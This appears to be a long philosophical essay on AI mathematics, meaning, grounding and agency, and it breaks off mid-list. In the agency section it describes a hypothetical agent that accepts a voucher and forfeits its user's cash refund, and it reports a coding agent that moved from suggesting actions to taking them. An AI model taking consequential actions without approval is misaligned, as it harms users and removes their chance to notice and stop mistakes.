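Number theorists have built a great deal of work on the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

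ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum defines the function only for some values of s, but mathematicians can extend it to almost all complex numbers. The values of s where the function equals zero determine how far the prime numbers deviate from their expected distribution. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero lies on the line where the real part of s is 1/2.

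Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that, working with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. By the next day, the organisations responsible for Lean had confirmed the proof, but it is too long for anyone to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that it was only 60,000.

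*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The argument starts from a sum, G(x), that measures the gap between a weighted count of the primes up to x and its expected value. If some zero of the zeta function had a real part of 0.6, gaps of this kind would grow roughly as fast as x⁰·⁶.

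1. The hard estimate puts a ceiling on certain combinations of these sums. They stay below x to the power 1/2 + 9ε, where ε can be as small as you like, throughout long stretches of numbers from Y to Y³ᐟ². There are such stretches beyond any point you choose.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push the sums through the ceiling in one of these stretches. So there are no zeros to the right.
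3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either, and all of them are on it.

Riemann proved the symmetry in the third step. The general idea of the second step, that a one-sided limit on such sums rules out zeros, goes back to Edmund Landau in the early twentieth century. The breakthrough must therefore be in the ceiling, but the guide lists tools for it that number theorists already used, including theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds. Nobody had combined them to get a ceiling that was low enough over long enough stretches.

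In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof used 12 fields, more than any of the other four, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic. He also recalls that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that solving such a problem would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected before. As far as anyone can tell, the proof contains no new type of mathematics, but it may well contain a new link between areas.

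Nobody yet knows which connection made the difference. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". It is also unclear how much Alpöge contributed. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he kept up earlier. The Exponential Time Hypothesis case is therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone.

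Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining vast numbers of moves. In principle, a machine could find a proof by trying every path through a tree of possible arguments, but a proof of 100 steps with only two options at each would mean about 10³⁰ paths. Leech and colleagues estimate that the October results took between 1 and 20 million tokens each, so the model must have skipped nearly every path. Choosing which paths to skip is much of what people mean by mathematical judgement.

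Models don't always produce proofs as long as the Riemann proof, either. Physics World reports that a language model took less than a page to solve an Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. Mathematicians had always started from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability, but the model started somewhere else. A system that followed the most common approach in its training text would have started from Erdős's framing too.

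### Proofs without understanding

Some critics object to the way these proofs arrive. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of history, people could prove a new theorem only if they grasped the ideas that made it true. With a formal proof that a machine can check but nobody can follow, a theorem can be proved without anyone grasping those ideas. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and repeat an argument they first made in the 1970s, that people come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and reusing it.

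This is a reasonable complaint about 60,000 pages of unreadable argument, but it doesn't show that the models only retrieve, since a proof can be both new and incomprehensible. It also doesn't apply to every result. The Decoder reports that a week after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding a result means making it fit in your brain, so that you could regenerate it from the idea. By this standard, no human understands the Riemann proof yet. We could test whether Claude does by giving a fresh copy a one-page outline and asking it to rebuild the argument. The test will soon be harder to run, because later models will have the proof in their training data.

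### Is a new combination enough?

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still reply that the models have only combined existing pieces. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* gives a careful version of this reply. It defines productivity as the power to combine given elements into new structures according to rules, and creativity as the use of that power in ways that suit the situation though nothing in it prompts them. It counts the disproof of the unit distance conjecture as productivity.

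The distinction comes from Descartes by way of the linguist Noam Chomsky. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli. On his account, someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to something about the painting. Chomsky (1959) answered that the person might instead have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, or asked about last summer's camping trip, and that we identify the stimulus only after hearing the response. A language model, by contrast, responds to a known prompt.

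This difference in what starts the work may be real, but it doesn't distinguish a model's proof from a person's. A doctoral student often gets her problem from a supervisor, and nobody thinks less of her solution for that. In this sense of "creativity", ordinary conversation is creative, while a brilliant proof may not be. The distinction leaves open whether the work itself is retrieval. It also relies on our failure to identify the causes of what people say. According to the essay, appealing to hidden causes inside the speaker explains nothing unless someone can say what they are. That is true, but a remark can have causes we don't know.

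Many human discoveries also combine existing ideas in new ways. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that as he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had been using in one area were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He concluded that mathematical invention is largely a matter of picking out the few useful combinations among a huge number of useless ones. Andrew Wiles closed the last gap in his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994 by combining two methods, neither of which had been enough alone.

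In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite trick in OpenAI's October solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a different field, and he had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative", and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also writes of "clever new ideas" in the October papers. You could still call the reuse of the trick retrieval, since the model almost certainly learned it from Sauer or from people who had read him. But Sauer begins his account by repeating the common view that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

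A stricter test would require new concepts. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois found a new way to study equations through their symmetries, and Georg Cantor made infinite sets a subject of their own. Nothing comparable is known to have come out of the Riemann proof, though it could contain something that nobody has noticed. If creativity requires new concepts of this kind, current models haven't shown that they have it, and neither have most mathematicians, including many who have proved important theorems.

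Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be, which these results don't cover. Most of the famous problems solved in 2026 came from people, who had spent decades deciding that they were worth solving. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 such problems. A model would show that it can find good conjectures if it proposed one that got mathematicians to drop what they were doing and work on it.

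## Whether a system trained on text has contact with the world

A page can contain everything a mathematician needs to check a proof, but it can only describe a coconut. A model trained only on text has processed many descriptions of coconuts, rain and restaurants without any contact with the things themselves, so some philosophers think its words for them are meaningless.

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle discussed a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could use stored information about restaurants to answer that question as a person would. Some researchers thought such a program literally understood the story.

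Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which shapes to hand out when certain shapes come in. He doesn't know that the shapes coming in are stories and questions, or that the shapes he hands out are answers. Eventually his answers look just like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

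Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well and German worse still. But he put the computer's understanding of the stories at zero, the same as his car's, and thought no improvement to the program would raise it.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

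Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Searle considered the idea that the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, and replied that the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese subsystem knows only that is the point in dispute. The example also relies on our intuition about what the man would understand, which is a poor guide when the system is a language model. GPT-3 has more than 100 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each. At one operation per second, a man working by hand would need over 6,000 years per token.

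The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle said that this concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough, because it adds a causal connection to the world. He also thought the connection wouldn't help. If he were inside the robot, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some of those he sent out would move the legs, but to him they would all be squiggles.

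Something similar is true of a brain, though. It receives nerve impulses, and no single neuron knows that they came from an eye. Searle answered that brains understand because of their particular causal powers, not because they run the right program. He thought a manufactured machine with the same powers could understand too, but he didn't identify those powers, which makes it hard to check whether a given machine has them.

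### The octopus

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It eventually answers one of them in place of the other, and its small talk is good enough to fool her. When a bear attacks her and she asks for help making a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

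The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut if it saw one. It may have learned that coconuts are brown and hairy, but it doesn't know what "brown" and "hairy" refer to either. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990, when he imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Bender and Koller concluded that no system can learn meaning from form alone, that is, from how words are arranged.

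The bear example is much less convincing now. Current models can give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they were trained on what thousands of people wrote about them, while the octopus had only heard two people chatting. The coconut example is harder to answer, since the octopus would only learn more about how words go together from more text.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

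### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, deny that models receive only form. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand just as your friend Luke texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants haven't said anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued that a word's history can settle what it refers to. On this view, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain the reference, because the only thing he has read about Peano is that one false sentence, which describes Gödel better. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by pointing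 at an elm and calling it a beech.

The words in a model's training text have histories like this, whether or not the model has access to those histories. If the model belongs to our linguistic community, its "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it belongs.

One reason to doubt that a language model's words refer to things in the world is that reference may require an intention. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have many possible interpretations, that only a speaker's intentions can settle which is correct, and that language models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a child who uses a name needs at most an implicit intention to use it as others do. It is unclear whether models have even that. According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers think a design that reproduces past usage can replace this intention, and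 others think mechanical repetition is enough.

If repetition is enough for words to refer, though, reference requires very little. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that a photocopied page still refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into a faulty photocopier by accident. They call such meaning derivative. New sentences can have it too, since a simple program that swapped one name for another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. This supports Shalizi's comparison of language models to library catalogues. It also means a model's words could refer to coconuts even if the model had no more contact with coconuts than a photocopier has.

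Lederman and Mahowald then describe a case that derivative meaning doesn't easily explain. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction against the Terror. This seems to be Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the model had no earlier use of the name to borrow. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this, but didn't test how reliably.

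Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation of why the new name refers to Robespierre is that the model intended it to. On Dennett's theory, the model has this intention if attributing it explains the model's behaviour well enough. The reference might instead come from the user, who intends the name to stand for whoever the model describes. Lederman and Mahowald object that a machine sending random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. They find similar problems with relying on the intentions of trainers, developers or readers.

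The Robespierre case may have a less ambitious explanation. The new name could get its reference from the description, since "Committee of Public Safety" already refers to something and enough descriptions of this kind single out one man. The picture is harder to explain, because the model has to keep track of which name goes with which part of something that didn't exist a moment earlier. But that might require only an internal record, which researchers can look for. Millière and Buckner mention experiments in which language models linked an entity to its attributes by giving them a matching internal label.

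### Meaning without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) questions whether meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine could exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to explain by pointing at stamps. You could make sense of a stamp made of clear glass, one larger than a house, or one that intelligent ants made out of scent. You had probably never considered these, so your concept can't be a list of the things it applies to. Your concept is roughly of something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.

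Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes mostly from its role among other concepts. The concept of a postage stamp, for example, depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. People's concepts shape what they write, so a model could learn these roles from text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

Piantadosi and Hill cite work showing that a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to which. In another experiment, researchers gave language models a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, and the models could then match other colour words to the right region of colour space. If the octopus already knew how colours were related to one another, it too might need only a few examples to connect all of them to what it sees.

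Conceptual role doesn't fully determine what a word refers to, however. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, "water" had the same conceptual role on both but referred to different liquids. Millière and Buckner add that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of the theory also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), another version of the paper about intentions, denies that even a model's "and" means anything, although the meaning of "and" plausibly consists of rules of inference.

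Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and expect that sensory input would enrich a model's concepts. People learned something important when they discovered that water is H₂O, but the word "water" already had meaning. If they are right, contact with the world makes a difference of degree to meaning.

### When is an internal state about something?

Arguments about the word "meaning" can go on for a long time, so it helps to have a test that we can apply to a network. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for an internal state to represent something:

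- **Information.** The state reliably carries information about the thing.
- **Use.** The system relies on that information, so changing the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense.

Researchers test the first condition by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read the information from the network's internal activity. They test the second by altering that activity and seeing what the network does.

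These conditions don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. Why is the response to a bee a mistake rather than a correct report of "fly or bee"? A common answer is that natural selection preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, later revised), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can give a model's states a function of this kind. If raters prefer accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help produce them because those states carry information about the world. Tracking the facts is then their function. When a model hallucinates, its states fail to perform that function but still have it, just as a weak heart still has the function of pumping blood. This gives a reply to Larrey, who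 took hallucinations to show that truth is not a norm for the machine at all.

The argument depends on what the training rewards. Raters can only reward what they believe is accurate, so training may preserve some of the model's states because they track what raters find convincing. The argument is stronger when a program runs the model's code or checks its proof, since persuasive wording doesn't affect the result.

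A state that tracks truth in general is also hard to find. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to tell true statements from false ones that did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes may have learned to recognise something like the style of a simple factual sentence. Models may still have a state that tracks truth, but these probes hadn't found it.

A random number generator could, by chance, produce exactly the weights of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained one would represent anything, because the other has no history of selection. So their kind of grounding can't explain why one model performs better than another. They also say that this grounding isn't enough for understanding. Neurons in a mammal's visual cortex may represent edges, but nobody thinks those neurons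 understand what an edge is.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks the problem remains unsolved but agrees that the relevant question is how a representation connects to things in the world. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that when people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in language that training can turn into stable numerical relations inside a model.

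### A network that learned Othello

The clearest evidence about what a network can represent after training on records alone comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. To know which moves are legal, you have to know each disc's current colour, which may have changed several times.

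In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a network of the same general type as a language model. They trained it only to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts listed the squares players had chosen, and the researchers did not give the network the rules or a picture of the board.

The researchers could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. Neel Nanda and other researchers then found that a very simple probe could do this if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network was sorting the discs into "mine" and "yours", which is more useful for choosing a move than sorting them into black and white.

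This satisfies the information condition. To test the use condition, researchers altered the activity representing one square, changing its disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so it had been using its record of the board to predict moves, and not just which moves tend to follow which in transcripts.

A rough calculation suggests why training might favour such a record. Sixty turns with about ten legal moves each would allow 10⁶⁰ games. But 64 squares that are black, white or empty allow at most:

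3⁶⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁰ positions

Many different games lead to the same position, so a network that tracks the position can treat them all alike, which is far more efficient than memorising them. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same argument about ordinary text, since people can describe one situation in a vast number of ways.

Later studies in 2024 found that Othello-GPT doesn't seem to use one compact method for working out the board. It combines many local rules that sometimes conflict, which researchers call a "bag of heuristics". One rule might cover only what happens to a particular square after a move at the end of its row. There is also no evidence that the network plays out future moves internally to choose a good one.

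I don't think this finding means Othello-GPT has no model of the board, because the interventions still worked. A taxi driver may know a city as hundreds of separate routes that don't quite fit together, and still know a lot about the city. But someone who relies on local rules is more likely to fail in an unusual situation, so the finding affects how far we can trust a network outside familiar cases.

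A more serious limit is that a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so the transcripts contained everything the network needed. Most of the world isn't like this. A description of a coconut, for example, doesn't determine how heavy it is. Whether Othello-GPT's record of the board is correct also depends on the actual game, so it isn't a clear example of Fazi's claim that language models build a world of their own. With coconuts, a model may have nothing comparable to check its record against.

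Evidence about large language models is less conclusive. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether these models use internal structures that match structures in the real world. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect predicting text to produce such structures only in limited areas. The colour experiments suggest that colour may be one of these areas.

### Pictures, robots and running code

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world. Their example is CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. They doubt that this training gives CLIP's internal states the function of tracking what is in the pictures, because it rewards only correct matches.

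A caption about a dog usually fits a photograph only if a dog was in front of the camera, so tracking dogs would help a network match captions to photographs. If learning to predict moves can lead a network to track an Othello board, learning to match captions could lead a network to track dogs.

Skeptics are more convincing about robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. The model's weights never change in response to what the robot does, so it doesn't learn from mistakes such as dropping a cup. Adding a body in this way gives the model no new contact with the world, much as Searle argued in response to the robot reply.

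In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and the robot's own movements. Some internal states survive this training because they help the robot complete tasks. Searle would say that the robot is still only processing symbols. But the robot reply he considered was about a fixed program with a camera attached, while these systems develop their internal states partly through the results of acting.

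Running code gives a model a narrower kind of contact with the world. Suppose a model writes a program to sort a list, runs it and gets an error message. The message is evidence about this program that no training document contained, and it corrects the model without relying on a person's opinion. The model can use that evidence in its next step, and during post-training the result can also change the model's weights.

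When a model works with tools and stored notes, it isn't obvious what has contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a representation would belong to the model, to a planning module or to the whole loop. This is a practical version of the systems reply. A model that can't reliably multiply large numbers might get every answer right with a calculator, and we could say either that the model now has better information or that a larger system does.

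Senses don't guarantee general reasoning either. Rothschild observed in 2024 that systems trained to predict video struggled even to produce sensible continuations.

### Could a thinker have no senses?

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that thinking doesn't require senses. In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel his own body. Avicenna thought the man would still know that he existed. Such a man might also be able to count, and perhaps to work out that there is no largest prime number, but he couldn't know what red looks like.

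If Chalmers is right, a model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think. But this doesn't mean that the model can think, because Avicenna's thought experiment assumes the man has a mind, and whether a language model has one is still in dispute.

Mandelkern and Linzen describe a case closer to a language model. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most of us would take him to mean it. But Izzy has a human brain, which evolution shaped over millions of years of contact with the world, and he presumably has feelings. The example shows that text can be enough for a mind like ours to refer to things it has never encountered, but it doesn't show that text is enough to produce a mind.

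The argument from reception holds that a mind has to learn how things are from the things themselves. This evidence challenges one part of it, the assumption that a system trained on records can learn only the records. Othello-GPT was trained only on transcripts, but it came to track the game they recorded. Models that learn from running code or moving a robot also get corrections that don't come from anyone's description.

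These experiments cannot test other versions of the argument. Someone who thinks that understanding unites a mind with the nature of a thing can accept every result about Othello and still say that the network tracks the board without understanding what a game is. No probe could settle that, because it would only find another internal state. For the same reason, a probe could not settle whether understanding requires feeling, as Pope Leo's encyclical suggests.

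## Whether a tool can become an agent by being extended

Engineers call a language model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools, but philosophers usually expect more of an agent. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about this mismatch, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or much moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the broadest sense anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, as acid acts on a coin. The word "agent" usually has a narrower meaning that involves intentional action.

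Anyone who thinks extending a tool can make it an agent in the narrower sense should be able to say which addition makes it one.

### Six systems and a refund

Suppose a German railway cancels your train and you want your money back. Six systems could help:

1. You look up *Erstattung* in a printed dictionary and find "refund". The book contains stored answers, and you do everything else.
2. You type "train cancelled refund" into a search engine, and it shows you the railway's claim form. This adds computation, because a program selects pages in response to your words.
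3. You type "Dear Sir or Madam, my train was cancelled" into a text predictor, and it continues the letter. This adds new text, produced from patterns that the predictor learned in training.
4. You ask a chat model for help, and it writes a polite, complete letter with a gap for your booking number. Post-training has added a standard for whole replies, because engineers rewarded the replies that people preferred.
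5. You run the same model in a loop with a browser, your email and a file of notes. It submits the claim, reads the railway's refusal two days later, finds a rule that the refusal overlooked and appeals. Its outputs now change things outside it and affect its later inputs, and the notes preserve the goal between steps.
6. You use a system that also revises its goals by learning. After a year of handling your travel, it has stopped pursuing small refunds, because they cost you more time than they were worth, and has started looking for trains that are rarely cancelled. Nobody told it to make either change.

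The first five are ordinary technology. Researchers have built simple systems similar to the sixth. These include agents that choose their own tasks to satisfy simulated needs such as social contact, though the researchers chose the needs.

### Learning from consequences

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an agent must have learned to do what it does. A bird that tries red pellets and likes them learns to peck whenever its visual system registers something red and pellet-shaped. A thermostat also responds selectively, but an engineer set up the connection between the temperature and its response.

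Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas because some of its internal patterns correlated with pandas, so it passes the test. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares each label with the correct one.

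Butlin's own test is sensitivity to instrumental value. An agent has learned to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can produce this sensitivity. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action and corrects it by this error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

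Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

Suppose a system learning to claim refunds can look up the booking number before it sends the form. Looking it up earns nothing immediately, so R is 0, and the current estimate of its value is 2. Sending a complete form has an estimated value of 8. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, so the algorithm raises its estimate for looking up the number. Repeated many times, this passes credit for the refund back to the early steps that led to it. (Engineers generally train language models with other algorithms, but those can also credit an early step with a later reward.)

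Pretraining doesn't reward a text predictor for steering text towards something easier to predict. A story would be easier to predict if it turned into a song with one repeated line, but the next words come from the training document whatever the model predicts. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a forum post, makes this point and concludes that such models have no apparent incentive to take steps whose benefits extend beyond a single prediction.

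Butlin later applied his test to language models. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, he regards a basic model as a borderline case because it can learn from its prompt what works. A chat model trained on human ratings passes with a qualification. Training can reward its early words for the reply they lead to, but it rewards the reply to a single prompt, not the course of a conversation.

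In a 2023 experiment called Smallville, 25 characters lived in a simulated town, each run by a language model with a memory and a list of goals. One, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited other characters and collected their suggestions. Butlin counts these characters as agents, and he is even more confident about systems that evaluate their own attempts and use the results in the next one. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a higher threshold and concludes that language models are not yet agents, but that adding memory and other modules might produce one.

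Butlin's line doesn't follow the order of the six systems, though. A search engine trained by reinforcement to keep people coming back for months could pass his test more easily than a basic text predictor, and a program that learns to play Atari games passes it without using any language. The test identifies a minimal kind of agency, which extending a tool can clearly produce.

The discount factor γ also shows why this difference of kind is superficial, because raising that one number takes the system from ignoring later rewards to being very sensitive to them. With γ at 0, Q-learning ignores everything after the immediate reward. With γ at 0.5, a reward ten steps later counts for about a thousandth of its size, and with γ at 0.9 it counts for about a third.

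### Having a goal and wanting something

The fifth system has a goal in the sense that it selects steps likely to get the refund, but Butlin doesn't think this is enough for it to want the refund. He uses a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, about a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man isn't looking for music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. Something in him combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios, but it has no connection to anything he cares about.

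According to slides from Sorbonne Université, Butlin adds two conditions for desire. The system has to use its goals in practical reasoning, meaning that it selects actions by a process whose function is to find what serves those goals. It also has to acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. People do this when frustration leads them to drop one of two conflicting ambitions, or when they decide on reflection that a craving isn't worth indulging.

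Whether a language model meets the first condition depends on whether it learned in training to work out what serves a goal or only to imitate the writing of people who do. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because their designers fixed their goals. The characters periodically drew lessons from their memories, but this didn't change those goals.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini think such agents plausibly have desires already, because the main theories of belief and desire imply it. They don't count a system as having desires if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes a marionette, because the puppeteer's plans explain each of its movements, but not the Smallville characters, because no designer planned each thing they said.

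This is a good reason to distinguish the characters from puppets, but it doesn't resolve the radio case, since nobody is controlling that man either. Butlin's second condition deals with his case better. It may be too strict as a definition, because people's stubborn cravings are still desires even when they fit badly with everything else those people want. It works better as a matter of degree. The sixth system would then want things to a greater extent than the fifth, because its experience changes what it pursues and its goals compete with one another.

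### Five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung doesn't look for a single line. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system tends towards certain states and returns to them after disturbances.
- **Autonomy.** It can start its own behaviour, and at higher levels it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
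- **Efficacy.** It affects the world without someone else carrying out its suggestions.
- **Planning.** It takes steps now for the sake of later results.
- **Intentionality.** It acts for reasons. Dung thinks that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them would be enough for this.

Following Dennett, Dung attributes goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. By this test, a pocket calculator has no goals, but a large text predictor has the goal of predicting text accurately. The predictor is goal-directed only in a minimal sense, since it wouldn't take a seemingly unhelpful step now to make its later predictions more accurate.

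A system can also be high on one dimension and very low on another. Someone with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving her eyes has little efficacy in Dung's sense, but she is still an agent and may plan years ahead. A model run in a loop has more efficacy than she does, but it probably has less of everything that matters for having reasons.

The chat model scores low on autonomy because it does nothing until someone sends a prompt. The loop improves on this only a little, even if a timer starts it every morning, since an alarm clock also starts by itself. Dung's higher level of autonomy requires a system to learn and to develop goals its designer didn't give it. This level is much more informative, and the sixth system reaches it.

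*Agency in humans and AI* (2026) also recommends thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of searching for one definition. This approach describes the sequence from dictionary to agent well, but it leaves open what would make a goal the system's own. Someone could accept a system's score on every dimension and still think it lacks goals of its own.

### Who is responsible for the refund?

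Suppose the fifth system accepts a travel voucher on your behalf, and you lose your right to the cash as a result. You might blame the company that built the system, or yourself for giving the system access to your email, but you probably wouldn't expect the model to pay you back.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), argue that agency can't be separated from this practice of holding someone to account. In their view, agency is something people attribute to one another, in ways that vary by place and legal setting, rather than a property inside an individual. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and they regard talk of models with "increasing agency" as nonsense. They also point out that a company could benefit from such talk, because blame for an accident might then fall on the "agent" instead of the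 company.

The warning about blame is sensible and holds on any theory of agency, but a theory that ties agency to accountability has trouble explaining what toddlers do. A two-year-old who throws her bowl at the wall has done something, although no court would hold her responsible for the damage. And a printed dictionary wouldn't start to act if everyone in a town began to blame it for its mistakes. Accountability seems better at explaining a further status that some agents have.

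A related question is when advice becomes an act. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, an account of a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, describes how its author gave the coding agent Claude Code full access to a virtual machine and watched it go from suggesting actions to taking them. The paper proposes four criteria: whether the output changes something outside the system, whether the system chooses the means, whether the effects would be hard to undo, and whether they matter for people, rights or resources.

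Accepting the voucher meets all four criteria. If the chat model had written the same acceptance and left you to send it, it would have given you advice. The two models could have identical weights and produce identical sentences, so at least in this case, the step from recommending to acting depends on what engineers connect to the model. That step also removes the pause when you might have noticed the clause about cash. The criteria are a good guide to when a person should have to approve an output, but we can't use them to tell whether the system has goals of its own.

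### Where living things come in

A bacterium swims towards sugar. It is far simpler than a language model, but on one influential view it is an agent and the model isn't. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system itself maintains the difference between what belongs to it and what doesn't. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because it suits us to group them, whereas a bacterium keeps producing the membrane that separates it from the water.
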